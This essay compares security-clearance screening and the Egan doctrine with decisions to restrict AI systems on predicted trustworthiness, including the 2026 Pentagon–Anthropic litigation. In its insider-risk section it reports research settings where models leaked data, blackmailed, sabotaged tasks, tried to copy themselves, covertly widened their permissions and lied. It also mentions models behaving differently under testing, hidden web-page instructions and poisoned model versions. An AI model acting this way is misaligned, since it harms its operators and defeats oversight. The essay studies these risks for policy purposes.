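# Security clearances and personnel screening as precedents for restricting AI systems on predicted trustworthiness

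## How people and AI systems are screened for future reliability

Personnel screening estimates how people will behave in a position of trust before they take it up. The screener tests everyone in a group, without suspecting anyone in particular, and rejects those they expect to be unreliable. The best-known form is the security clearance, an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information. A person must be cleared before getting any access. Private employers run simpler versions, and neither they nor the government need proof of past wrongdoing to reject someone.

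Companies and governments that use AI systems now make decisions similar to those in personnel screening. A model with access to an agency's files could leak them, and the official who grants the access has to judge beforehand whether it will. How useful personnel screening is as a precedent depends on how it works. The American clearance system is convenient to study because the government publishes both its criteria and quarterly figures on its own performance.

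### An applicant's path to a clearance

In a hypothetical case, a defence contractor has offered a network engineer a job maintaining Top Secret systems. She has never broken a rule at work, but she owes $70,000, nearly all of it for hospital bills from a child's illness.

A candidate cannot apply for a security clearance on her own. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a 2026 guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues from the American research institute RAND, lists up to six steps, starting with a conditional job offer and sponsorship by a government agency. The level of clearance depends on how much harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential information, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Higher levels require a deeper investigation.

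The engineer then fills in a questionnaire, which can take many hours. Walsh and colleagues' *Guide to Completing the Vetting Questionnaire* shows how much it covers. She accounts for every home and job over the required period, with no gaps. She lists her relatives, her former spouses, her private foreign travel, and any foreigners she is bound to by affection or obligation. She reports marijuana use even if her state permits it, and arrests even if a court has since expunged them. She also discloses unpaid taxes and delinquent federal debts, with the reason for each and what she has done about it.

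The agency checks an applicant's answers against credit, citizenship and law-enforcement databases before anyone interviews her. Some agencies then let an applicant start work, or grant an interim clearance, on this partial forecast of her reliability while the full inquiry continues. About 80 per cent of workers in federal vetting of all kinds do not have to wait for a final decision before they start, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees vetting reform. Only about half of agencies had supplied data to the council.

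An investigator then verifies the form, pulls records, and talks to the engineer and to people who know her. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does more than 95 per cent of these investigations. Investigations for high-risk posts, which include those requiring Top Secret clearances, took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, according to the council's main *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). The file then goes to an adjudicator at the sponsoring agency, who weighs the findings and grants or refuses the clearance. This step is called adjudication, and the investigator has no vote in it.

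### Thirteen guidelines and the whole person

Adjudicators across the executive branch apply one rulebook, Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD 4. It consists mainly of ODNI's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), ODNI being the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which sets clearance policy. The thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, cover:

- allegiance to the United States (A), foreign influence (B) and foreign preference (C)
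- sexual behaviour (D), personal conduct (E) and financial considerations (F)
- alcohol consumption (G), drug involvement and substance misuse (H) and psychological conditions (I)
- criminal conduct (J), handling protected information (K), outside activities (L) and use of information technology (M)

For each lettered guideline, ODNI states the concern, then lists conditions that could disqualify an applicant and conditions that could mitigate the concern. Many of the disqualifying conditions involve no wrongdoing. Under Guideline B, for example, a brother who lives abroad counts against the applicant if the tie creates a heightened risk of foreign pressure or coercion. ODNI acknowledges how little an adjudicator can observe about loyalty: "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators."

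The adjudicator does not add up points, and there is no passing score. ODNI asks for an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, which means weighing all reliable information, past and present, favourable and unfavourable. For any troubling conduct the adjudicator considers nine factors:

1. its nature, extent and seriousness
2. the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
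3. how often it happened and how recently
4. the person's age and maturity at the time
5. how far the person took part voluntarily
6. rehabilitation or other lasting change
7. the motive
8. the potential for pressure, coercion, exploitation or duress
9. the likelihood that the conduct will continue or recur

Most factors on the list concern past conduct, but adjudicators use them mainly to predict future conduct. An applicant's age at the time of a theft, for example, helps them judge whether the applicant will steal again. ODNI also treats an applicant's honesty during screening as evidence of future conduct. A deliberate lie on the questionnaire matters partly because it "may be predictive" of how the person will protect secrets, so concealing an arrest can hurt an application more than the arrest itself.

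Although adjudicators weigh the whole person, concerns under a single guideline can be enough to refuse a clearance, even without a recent incident or a pattern, and any doubt counts against the applicant. The adjudicator may instead recommend approval with an exception on record if measures exist that would manage a specific risk, or approval with a warning if the concern is too slight for refusal. Agencies may also add their own requirements, and because they can tolerate different risks, one may accept an applicant whom another would turn down.

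A favourable finding does not by itself give the engineer access to classified information. She must also have a need to know the particular information for her work and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The government thus judges whether she is trustworthy separately from what she needs to see.

### How a debt becomes a forecast

The engineer's $70,000 debt falls under Guideline F, where ODNI lists inability to pay debts as a concern separate from unwillingness to pay them. She therefore has a security problem even though nobody accuses her of anything. ODNI reasons that a person who lives beyond their means may lack self-control or disregard rules, and may handle secrets in the same way. Debt can also be a symptom of another problem, such as gambling or heavy drinking, and someone who is financially overextended is at greater risk of having to do something illegal for money. Walsh and colleagues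 add in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* that hardship can make people more open to outside influence.

Because her debt comes from hospital bills, it is only weak evidence of poor character. ODNI lists medical emergencies among the causes beyond a person's control, which mitigate the concern if the person acted responsibly afterwards. Investigators can use her records and interviews to establish whether gambling contributed to the debt. But she has to repay the debt even if she wasn't at fault, so she still has a motive to accept money from a foreign intelligence officer. A repayment plan that she is keeping to, or credit counselling with clear signs that the problem is coming under control, would help address this concern. With either in place, her chances are reasonable, since debt or even bankruptcy does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

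Someone who owed the same $70,000 to casinos would face all of these inferences. The adjudicator would reach different forecasts for the two people even if their credit reports showed the same balance, because the forecast depends on how the debt arose.

This reasoning involves two inferences, one from character and one from motive. The inference from character concerns a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, whether or not they have arisen. The inference from motive concerns the circumstances themselves, which would worry an adjudicator even about a person of good character. Adjudicators have to make both inferences without numerical estimates. Guideline F, for example, includes no estimate of how many people with large debts go on to sell secrets.

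### Checks after the clearance

If the engineer gets her clearance, she enters continuous vetting, which replaces a new investigation every few years with ongoing automated checks. These cover terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and anything else her agency considers relevant. She must also report certain changes in her life and worrying behaviour by her colleagues.

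When a check raises an alert, DCSA first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, investigators and adjudicators then gather facts and may help the person fix the problem, or may suspend or revoke the clearance. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reported that unresolved alerts had kept some contractor employees from moving to new positions.

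The change from periodic to continuous checks is recent. DCSA (2026) announced in May that contractors' staff would submit an updated questionnaire every five years instead of undergoing periodic reinvestigation, and at the end of June it retired the old reinvestigations almost entirely. Walsh and colleagues write that all federal employees, contractors and service members are now enrolled in continuous checks. The Performance Accountability Council puts enrolment at 78 per cent of the workforce. It reports that the national security population is already enrolled and that low-risk staff are not due to start until 2027.

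Britain still relies on the older model of periodic review. Paul Martin, a fellow of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describes the system in RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover* (2025). UK Security Vetting checks people for most government departments, and policy requires a formal review of the standard Security Clearance only after ten years. Developed Vetting, the highest level, can go seven years without one, and backlogs often lengthen both intervals. Martin objects that a check is valid only up to the day it is done, and that clean records do not prove people's past good behaviour, "let alone their future trustworthiness". Continuous vetting addresses the first objection but does less about the second, because it too consists largely of searching databases for adverse entries.

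### The polygraph and the integrity test

Some American agencies also use a polygraph, which records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance while the examinee answers yes-or-no questions. The examiner compares reactions to the relevant questions with reactions to comparison questions. A stronger reaction to the relevant questions suggests deception, or at least a reason to probe further. ODNI's *Use of Polygraph in Support of Personnel Security Determinations* (2020) recognises two screening versions: a counterintelligence test on espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks and unreported foreign contacts, and an expanded test that adds crime, drugs and falsified security forms. Under SEAD 4, an agency may not refuse anyone a clearance solely on the examiner's reading of the charts, though unreasonable refusal to take the test can count against a person. Screening before a clearance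 is especially difficult because the act the agency fears has not happened, according to the National Academies' *Lie Detection and the Polygraph* (2003). The examiner can ask only about past acts of other kinds, and must assume that someone who lies about those is more likely to commit the feared one. Most federal agencies don't use the polygraph. Intelligence agencies repeat it every few years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), which also reported a draft Pentagon plan for random tests. Most US police departments use it in hiring. The Energy Department used it heavily but stopped using it for general screening without specific cause, according to FAS's *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*.

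An integrity test is a questionnaire that employers give job applicants to predict theft, rule-breaking and similar conduct at work. *Integrity/Honesty Tests*, a page from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), classes it as a kind of personality test and links low integrity with theft, violence, sabotage, disciplinary trouble and absenteeism. Overt tests ask what applicants think of stealing, or whether taking small items home from work counts as stealing, and what they have taken in the past. Others disguise their purpose by asking general questions about personality. Employers have used such tests for decades, according to *Your Cheating Heart*, an article from SHRM, the American association of personnel managers. It describes a Dallas hotel company with 850 employees that makes the test the first step in hiring at all its properties. "If you fail, you go no further," its personnel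 director said. This differs sharply from the whole-person rule, because a score below the cut-off ends the application and no adjudicator considers circumstances such as hospital bills.

### The parallel decisions about an AI system

Trusting an AI system involves at least three separate decisions, often made by different parties. The developer decides whether to release the model to anyone outside the company, and if so to whom. The organisation that deploys the model decides on its access, meaning which data it can read and which tools it can operate, such as a code repository, an email account or a payment system. Someone must also decide on the model's autonomy, meaning which actions it may take without a human approving each one.

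Organizations can restrict an AI system's release, access to information, and autonomy separately. A company might release a chatbot to the public without giving it access to anyone's files. A bank might let a model read its entire codebase and propose changes, but require an engineer to approve each one. This restriction on autonomy would stop the model from installing a flaw unnoticed only if the engineer reads carefully, and the model could still learn what the code contains. Access therefore needs its own decision, much as a cleared employee still needs a reason to see a particular file. Refusing access affects one deployment, while deciding not to release a model affects every copy of it and every user who would have put it to honest use.

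Clearance investigators can check a person's credit history and interview former neighbours. An AI model has neither, so developers and outside testers put it in staged situations and observe what it does. The model may detect that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result.

There are also two reasons for withholding a model, and a single decision can rest on both. The first is that people may misuse it. A model that explains to any customer how to culture a dangerous virus is following instructions, so the untrustworthy party is the customer, and the natural remedies are to filter requests and check who gets an account. The second is that the model itself may misbehave. When asked to review a program for flaws, it might plant one, or it might send files to a place that nobody mentioned. This can happen even if the customer is trustworthy.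 A security clearance is a judgement about whether the person who will hold the access is reliable, so the comparison with personnel screening applies only to misbehaviour by the model itself.

Some cases are hard to classify as either misuse or misbehaviour. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in a web page that cause a model reading it to act against its user. This suggests misuse, since a person with bad intentions started it. But clearance practice gives some reason to call it misbehaviour, because adjudicators treat susceptibility to manipulation as a fact about the applicant. An agency would refuse to clear an engineer whom any stranger could talk into copying files, even though the idea was the stranger's.

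### AI models on classified networks

In 2026, AI models began to work alongside people who hold clearances, which made all this a practical matter for the clearance system. The memo *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix et al., 2026) collects the public reports. The US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, grades its computing environments by the sensitivity of their data, and now runs AI models at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are classified. Its general AI platform, GenAI.mil, has passed 1.3 million users. Staff can build AI agents there, and the department has authorised those agents to work at Impact Level 5, on its most sensitive unclassified data. According to press reports cited in the memo, the National Security Agency uses limited-release models to look for exploitable vulnerabilities, and the military uses systems that include AI to identify and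 rank targets in live operations.

In security, an insider is someone with legitimate access who could use it to do harm, knowingly or not. Pistillo and colleagues, most of whom work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argue that a model on such a network is an insider. They cite research settings in which models have leaked information, used blackmail, sabotaged tasks and tried to copy themselves elsewhere. Models have also covertly extended their own permissions and lied about what they had done. In their memo, they call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. That is defensible for the kinds of access and harm involved, but it is an overstatement if it also means that harm is equally likely, because they give no estimate of likelihood. They concede that a model's behaviour in a contrived test may not carry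 over to ordinary use, but add that occasional anomalies have already occurred outside the laboratory.

Most federal definitions of insider risk refer to "a person" or to "personnel", because their drafters had only people in mind. An engineer with hospital bills must satisfy an adjudicator before she gets access to the network, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency keeps checking her credit for as long as she holds the job. It is unclear whether any insider-risk programme applies to the AI models running on the machines she maintains.

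## The legal case for refusing access on a prediction

American law lets the government refuse a clearance without proving that the applicant has done anything wrong or ever will. The main authority is the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The case concerned a labourer's job, but lower courts have since applied the decision to cases with very different facts.

### A labourer at a submarine base

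Thomas Egan started work in November 1981 at the Trident Naval Refit Facility in Bremerton, Washington, where the Navy repairs and resupplies submarines that carry nuclear weapons. The Navy classed every job there as sensitive, so Egan could keep his job only if he passed a security check. Until then he did limited work and could not board a submarine.

In February 1983 the Navy told Egan that it intended to refuse him a clearance. It cited his convictions for assault and for having a gun as a felon, and two earlier convictions for carrying a loaded firearm, which he had left off his job application. It also cited his own statements that he had once had drinking problems and had spent the last 28 days of a sentence in an alcohol rehabilitation programme. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not read the form as asking about convictions more than seven years old,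 and that alcohol had given him no trouble for three years. He also sent favourable material from his supervisors. The Navy still refused him the clearance, though the file contained no sign that he had ever mishandled a secret. It had no non-sensitive job to offer him at the base, and in July it dismissed him.

A federal employee dismissed "for cause" can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a body outside the employing agency. The Board upholds a dismissal only if a preponderance of the evidence supports it, meaning the agency is more likely right than wrong. An official of the Board ruled for Egan. She held that the Navy had to prove the conduct it relied on and show that this conduct could harm national security. She could not tell whether the refusal was justified because the Navy had not submitted its criteria. The full Board overruled her, and a divided appeals court then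 overruled the Board. The Supreme Court took up what Justice Harry Blackmun called the "narrow question" of whether the civil service statute let the Board examine the reasons for refusing a clearance.

The Court held, by five votes to three, that the Board could not review whether an agency was right to refuse a clearance, which is for the agency alone to decide. The Board may check that the job required a clearance, that the agency actually refused it, that the agency followed the required procedure, and that it could not feasibly have moved the employee to a non-sensitive post.

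### Blackmun's argument

Blackmun first argued that the power to control national security information, and to decide who is trustworthy enough to see it, comes mainly from the President's role as commander in chief and does not depend on an Act of Congress. He concluded that no one has a "right" to a clearance. Officials grant clearances at their discretion, so an applicant who is turned down has not lost anything that was theirs.

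He then wrote that a refusal does not pass judgement on a person's character and is "only an attempt to predict his possible future behavior". The agency is asking whether the person might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure. Its forecast can draw on past conduct, but it can also rest on facts that involve no conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. If the network engineer with the hospital bills complained that she had done nothing wrong, this part of the opinion would defeat her complaint, because the agency can predict a risk without finding any wrongdoing.

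Blackmun added that forecasts must come from people with expertise in protecting secrets. He held that an outside body without that expertise cannot reasonably review the substance of their judgement or decide "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error".

Of the two claims, the one about the margin of error seems to me stronger, or at least easier to defend. Deciding how many reliable people an agency should turn away to keep out one spy means weighing one kind of harm against another, and it makes sense to leave that decision to whoever will have to answer for a leak. The claim about expertise is weaker. Blackmun quoted an earlier ruling that called the granting of clearances "an inexact science at best", and he cited no evidence that officials' forecasts tend to come true. If officials forecast badly, the case for deferring to them has to rest on their responsibility rather than their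 skill.

Under a 1953 executive order and later regulations, an agency may grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Blackmun took this to mean that clearance decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials".

### Who has to prove what

Normally, whoever wants to take something away from a person has to justify it. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an agency that dismisses a clerk for theft must show that the clerk probably stole. Under the "clearly consistent" standard, the burden falls on the applicant, who starts without access and is refused it if any doubt remains.

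Suppose Egan's file had supported a one-in-ten chance that he would one day compromise something secret. The Navy would have lost if it had to prove that he probably would, but the same chance would have been more than enough to refuse him if access had to be clearly consistent with national security. Blackmun thought that a Board used to asking what is more likely than not would drift towards requiring proof that harm was probable, and would end up second-guessing the agency.

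That worry is less compelling than it looks, because the two standards can operate together. A preponderance test governs how sure a tribunal must be of the facts, while the "clearly consistent" test governs which facts are enough for a refusal. The Board could have asked whether Egan probably had the convictions the Navy listed, and then whether those convictions left room for doubt about giving him access. Egan might well have lost, but he would have won if the Navy had confused him with someone else. Under the majority's rule, nobody outside the Navy would check for that mistake.

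Justice Byron White, in a dissent joined by Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, expected the Board's review to be "suitably deferential" even under the preponderance standard. He noted that the Board already judged loyalty and trustworthiness in ordinary dismissals, that it could inspect classified papers in private, and that courts had reviewed clearance refusals before without any documented harm to national security.

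White's main objection was statutory. Congress had written a special procedure for dismissals on security grounds, under which the agency head makes the final decision without review by the Board, but the employee gets written charges and a hearing inside the agency. The Navy could have used it but chose the ordinary procedure, which provides for a hearing before the Board. The majority then held that the Board could not review the reasons for denying Egan's clearance. White concluded that Congress had meant every dismissed employee to have a hearing on the reasons, either in the agency or before the Board, and that Egan had received neither. Blackmun replied that Egan had received the reasons, a chance to see the evidence and respond, and an internal appeal. He added that the special procedure was harsher in other ways, since it allowed suspension without pay.

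White probably had the stronger argument about the wording of the statute, but for the use of *Egan* as a precedent, it matters more that the two sides disagreed little about prediction. The justices split over who may check the government's prediction about a person. White accepted that the government has a compelling interest in protecting its secrets, and he did not question that it may refuse people access based on a prediction.

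### Wider and narrower readings

Lower courts soon extended *Egan* beyond the Board. In *Dorfmont v. Brown* (1990), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied it to a defence contractor's employee who had sued after losing her clearance. The judges held that courts, like the Board, may not review the merits of such a decision. They also reasoned that if nobody has a right to a clearance, losing one does not deprive a person of "liberty" or "property", which the Constitution's guarantee of due process protects.

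*Foote v. Moniz* (2014), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, extended the rule from *Egan* to a reliability certification that was not a clearance, and to a claim under a civil rights statute. The applicant wanted an Energy Department post that required certification under the Human Reliability Program, which assesses whether people who work with nuclear weapons and materials are mentally and physically fit for it. The department declined to certify him, he alleged racial discrimination, and the court held that *Egan* barred his claim. Of the cases in this line, *Foote* is the closest to a decision about an AI system, because the department was asking whether a person would behave dependably around something dangerous, which is a wider question than whether he would keep a secret.

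*Egan* can be read more narrowly. It interpreted a civil service statute, and Blackmun presented it that way. He wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude in military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", which implies that Congress could do so. On this reading, the passages about the commander in chief explain why the Court would not assume that Congress had given the Board a power it never mentioned, but they leave clearances subject to law.

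Some later decisions fit this reading. In *Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly ruled them out. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), the D.C. Circuit kept *Egan*'s protection for the trained official who makes the forecast but allowed, in principle, a discrimination claim against colleagues who report a security concern they know to be false.

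### Where the justification stops

In June 1988, four months after *Egan*, Congress set much tighter limits on private employers. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most of them from requiring or even asking a job applicant to take a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses.

The Act does not apply to federal, state or local government employers, and the federal government may also give polygraph tests to the staff of certain defence and intelligence contractors. Security firms that guard sensitive sites, and companies that handle controlled drugs, may test some applicants. Any other private employer may test an employee only while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, and only if the employee had access to the missing property and the employer reasonably suspects them. Even then, the employer needs further evidence before it can act on the result.

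An ordinary employer, such as a department store, may use a polygraph under certain conditions to investigate a past incident, but not to predict what a job applicant will do. An intelligence agency may give that same applicant the test. The difference comes from the agency's presidential authority and the grave harm that losing its secrets could cause, not from anything about prediction.

However, the Act restricts devices and does not cover questionnaires, so the Dallas hotel company can keep rejecting everyone who fails its integrity test. Congress restricted one intrusive and disputed method of forecasting but still allowed private employers to refuse people based on other forecasts, subject to the rest of employment law.

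### From an applicant to a supplier

Most of Blackmun's argument applies readily to an AI model. A model has no right to be on a classified network. Officials can refuse it access based on a prediction, without accusing it of anything. Someone has to decide what margin of error is acceptable, and it is reasonable to keep the model out when in doubt. White's concern for employees who lose their livelihoods has no obvious counterpart, at least in present law, since a model cannot sue over a lost job.

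But the company that makes a model can sue, because it has contracts, a reputation and constitutional rights. In 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic's Claude models as a security risk. The litigation that followed is the closest AI counterpart to *Egan* so far, though it was mostly about the company rather than the models.

The facts are in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which also investigates applicants for clearances, had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout, Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, while the two sides were discussing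 Claude's use on the GenAI.mil platform, the Department of War asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

Part of Anthropic's reason was a forecast about its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might do. Screening is supposed to inform this kind of judgement about a model's autonomy, and in this case the developer made it. The department held that it decides how to fight within the law and that no supplier may veto its decisions.

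On 27 February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March. Because his department relied on two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

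### Was the risk in the models or in the vendor?

The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He chiefly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. He also raised what sound like worries about the models, writing that AI models are easily manipulated, that Claude could "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that the department would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

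Little of the government's technical case held up in the lawsuit. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before it goes into use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other opaque AI model. It then argued only that Anthropic might poison a future version and that it could no longer trust the company not to.

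So the stated risk was the vendor's future conduct. The technology matters only because it makes the vendor hard to check. A buyer who can read every line of a program does not have to trust whoever wrote it, but nobody can yet read a large language model that way. This is a serious reason to care about the reliability of every AI supplier, so it cannot explain why the department singled out this one.

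### The August ruling against the Pentagon

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She struck down the designation and barred the administration from enforcing the measures Anthropic had challenged (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*).

The government had argued, much as *Egan* did, that predicting supply chain risk was within the department's special expertise, so the court's review should be at its "most deferential". Lin answered that even with maximum deference she could find no "articulable basis" for suspecting that Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. The company had openly insisted on contract terms, and one of its executives had reportedly questioned a particular military use of Claude without doing anything to stop it. Lin thought it unreasonable to infer from this that the company would poison a model. She relied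 on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a free speech case, rather than *Egan* for the limits of deference.

The outcomes differed in large part because the law before her, Section 3252 of the military procurement code, requires far more of an official who wants to exclude someone than the clearance rules do.

| | A clearance, under *Egan* | A supplier, under Section 3252 as Lin read it |
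|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct officials predict | The person who would hold the access | The company that supplies the system |
| What they fear | Any compromise of secrets, willing or not | Covert sabotage or subversion by an adversary |
| What they must find in order to refuse | That access is not clearly consistent with national security | That exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive would do |
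| Who gains from a doubt | The government | The supplier |
| What an outside body can review | Procedure | Procedure and substance |

Lin found that the department had failed on procedure as well. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who had negotiated with the party being assessed, wrote the assessment instead. In the clearance system, by contrast, even the investigator has no vote on the outcome.

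Lin also concluded that the stated reason for the designation was not the real one. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply its models, which implied that they were essential to national security. The day after it, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. According to the memorandum, the risk had grown as Anthropic became more hostile "through the press". Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand.

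The government replied that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if its real aim had been to punish criticism. It also said that ordinary procurement rules would not stop subcontractors from supplying Claude. Lin countered that Anthropic's two restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the memorandum did not mention subcontractors.

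The judge accepted that the department's testing would reveal a vulnerability planted by Anthropic, because the government offered no evidence that it wouldn't. That finding settles the point between these two parties, but it does not show that tests can find a flaw that a skilled developer has deliberately hidden.

Lin repeatedly acknowledged that the department may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. But she would not let it go further by labeling a company an adversary and cutting it off from other customers. *Egan* rests partly on the idea that a refusal implies nothing shameful about the person refused, which would be hard to say of this designation.

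### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the three judges who would later decide it declined to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. In that order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they too traced the determination to a refusal by Anthropic, not to anything Claude had done. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict.

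At the May hearing, the judges paid more attention to the models themselves. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted and was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas also thought it made little difference whether one looked at the current model or the next, because AI three months on would be "totally different", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). His point is a fair reply to the evidence that deployed models cannot change. A department that depends on a supplier for successive models has to predict how the supplier will behave, however well it has tested the current one.

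On 25 September the court ruled for the department by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude, by the department or its contractors, posed a risk covered by the Act. According to the summary on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* page, the majority reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility, and that he had stayed within the limits of the Act and the Constitution. The summary does not mention *Egan*, but the reasoning is close to Blackmun's because it leaves the acceptable level of risk to the official who will answer for the result.

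Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" in the record and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Her dissent was based on the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that she argued Anthropic met this definition, but its sentence is almost certainly missing a "not", because that view would have been a reason to join the majority.

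The two rulings apply different statutes, so they do not formally contradict each other, but they take very different views of what support a prediction needs. Lin wanted some specific reason to think that this company would turn to sabotage. The D.C. Circuit majority accepted less, and its supporters think military procurement ought to work this way. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, took the central point to be that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That is a persuasive reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to find a security risk, since a supplier that states its limits in the contract has told the buyer what to expect.

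Critics of the ruling have focused on its breadth. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling treats more kinds of conduct as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain about their legal position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faulted the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own statements about the threats it had in mind suggested a different reading.

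On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The petition was still pending in the second half of November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

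## Whether refusal on a prediction is fair to the one refused

An agency can lawfully refuse the network engineer because of what it predicts she will do, but she can still complain that this is unfair. Barbara Underwood's *Law and the Crystal Ball* (1979) addresses this kind of complaint. It discusses institutions that select people by predicting their behaviour, using either a statistical formula or an official's judgement of the individual.

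Underwood cared about which facts go into a forecast as well as how accurate it is. *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021) quotes her view that factors beyond a person's control "present the greatest threat to individual autonomy". If nothing a person does can change the forecast, they have no say in how the institution treats them. Underwood also warned against using some factors that people can control, such as conduct generally regarded as private, because doing so gives everyone a reason to change their private lives.

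Clearance rules conflict with both warnings. They let screeners consider facts a person did not choose, such as the illness of the engineer's child or where a brother lives, and private conduct, such as using marijuana at home in a state that allows it. If screeners had to ignore all such facts, they would have little left to consider beyond criminal records and past mishandling of secrets. So either the clearance system is deeply unfair, or autonomy matters less when an agency refuses access than when, say, a parole board decides how long to keep someone in prison.

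### The case for refusing

Refusing someone need not involve blaming them, and some of the most radical objections to prediction apply only to blame. In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik considers a defendant accused of a gun crime who lives in a neighbourhood where such crimes are common. Most people would think it wrong for the prosecution to use the crime rate as evidence of guilt. Pundik explains this by arguing that criminal courts implicitly rely on a particular theory of free will. On that theory, a culpable act must be free and a free act has no probability, so no statistic can bear on whether this person freely committed the crime. Pundik applies the argument only to findings of culpability, which clearance adjudicators do not make.

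Extending the theory to screening anyway has an odd consequence. Pundik accepts that people are often predictable, as when someone drinks coffee almost every morning, but holds that whatever makes an act predictable also makes it unfree. A screener could then forecast a betrayal that debt or addiction had determined, but not one that an employee freely chose, although clearance agencies hope to forecast both.

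Refusal also withholds a benefit and leaves the applicant free to look for other work, whereas the best-known moral objections to prediction concern the loss of liberty. Jorgensen cites two legal philosophers, Ronald Dworkin, who thought it unjust to detain anyone on an actuarial prediction, however accurate, and Antony Duff, who held that respect for autonomy requires a "presumption of harmlessness" until a person's own criminal conduct defeats it.

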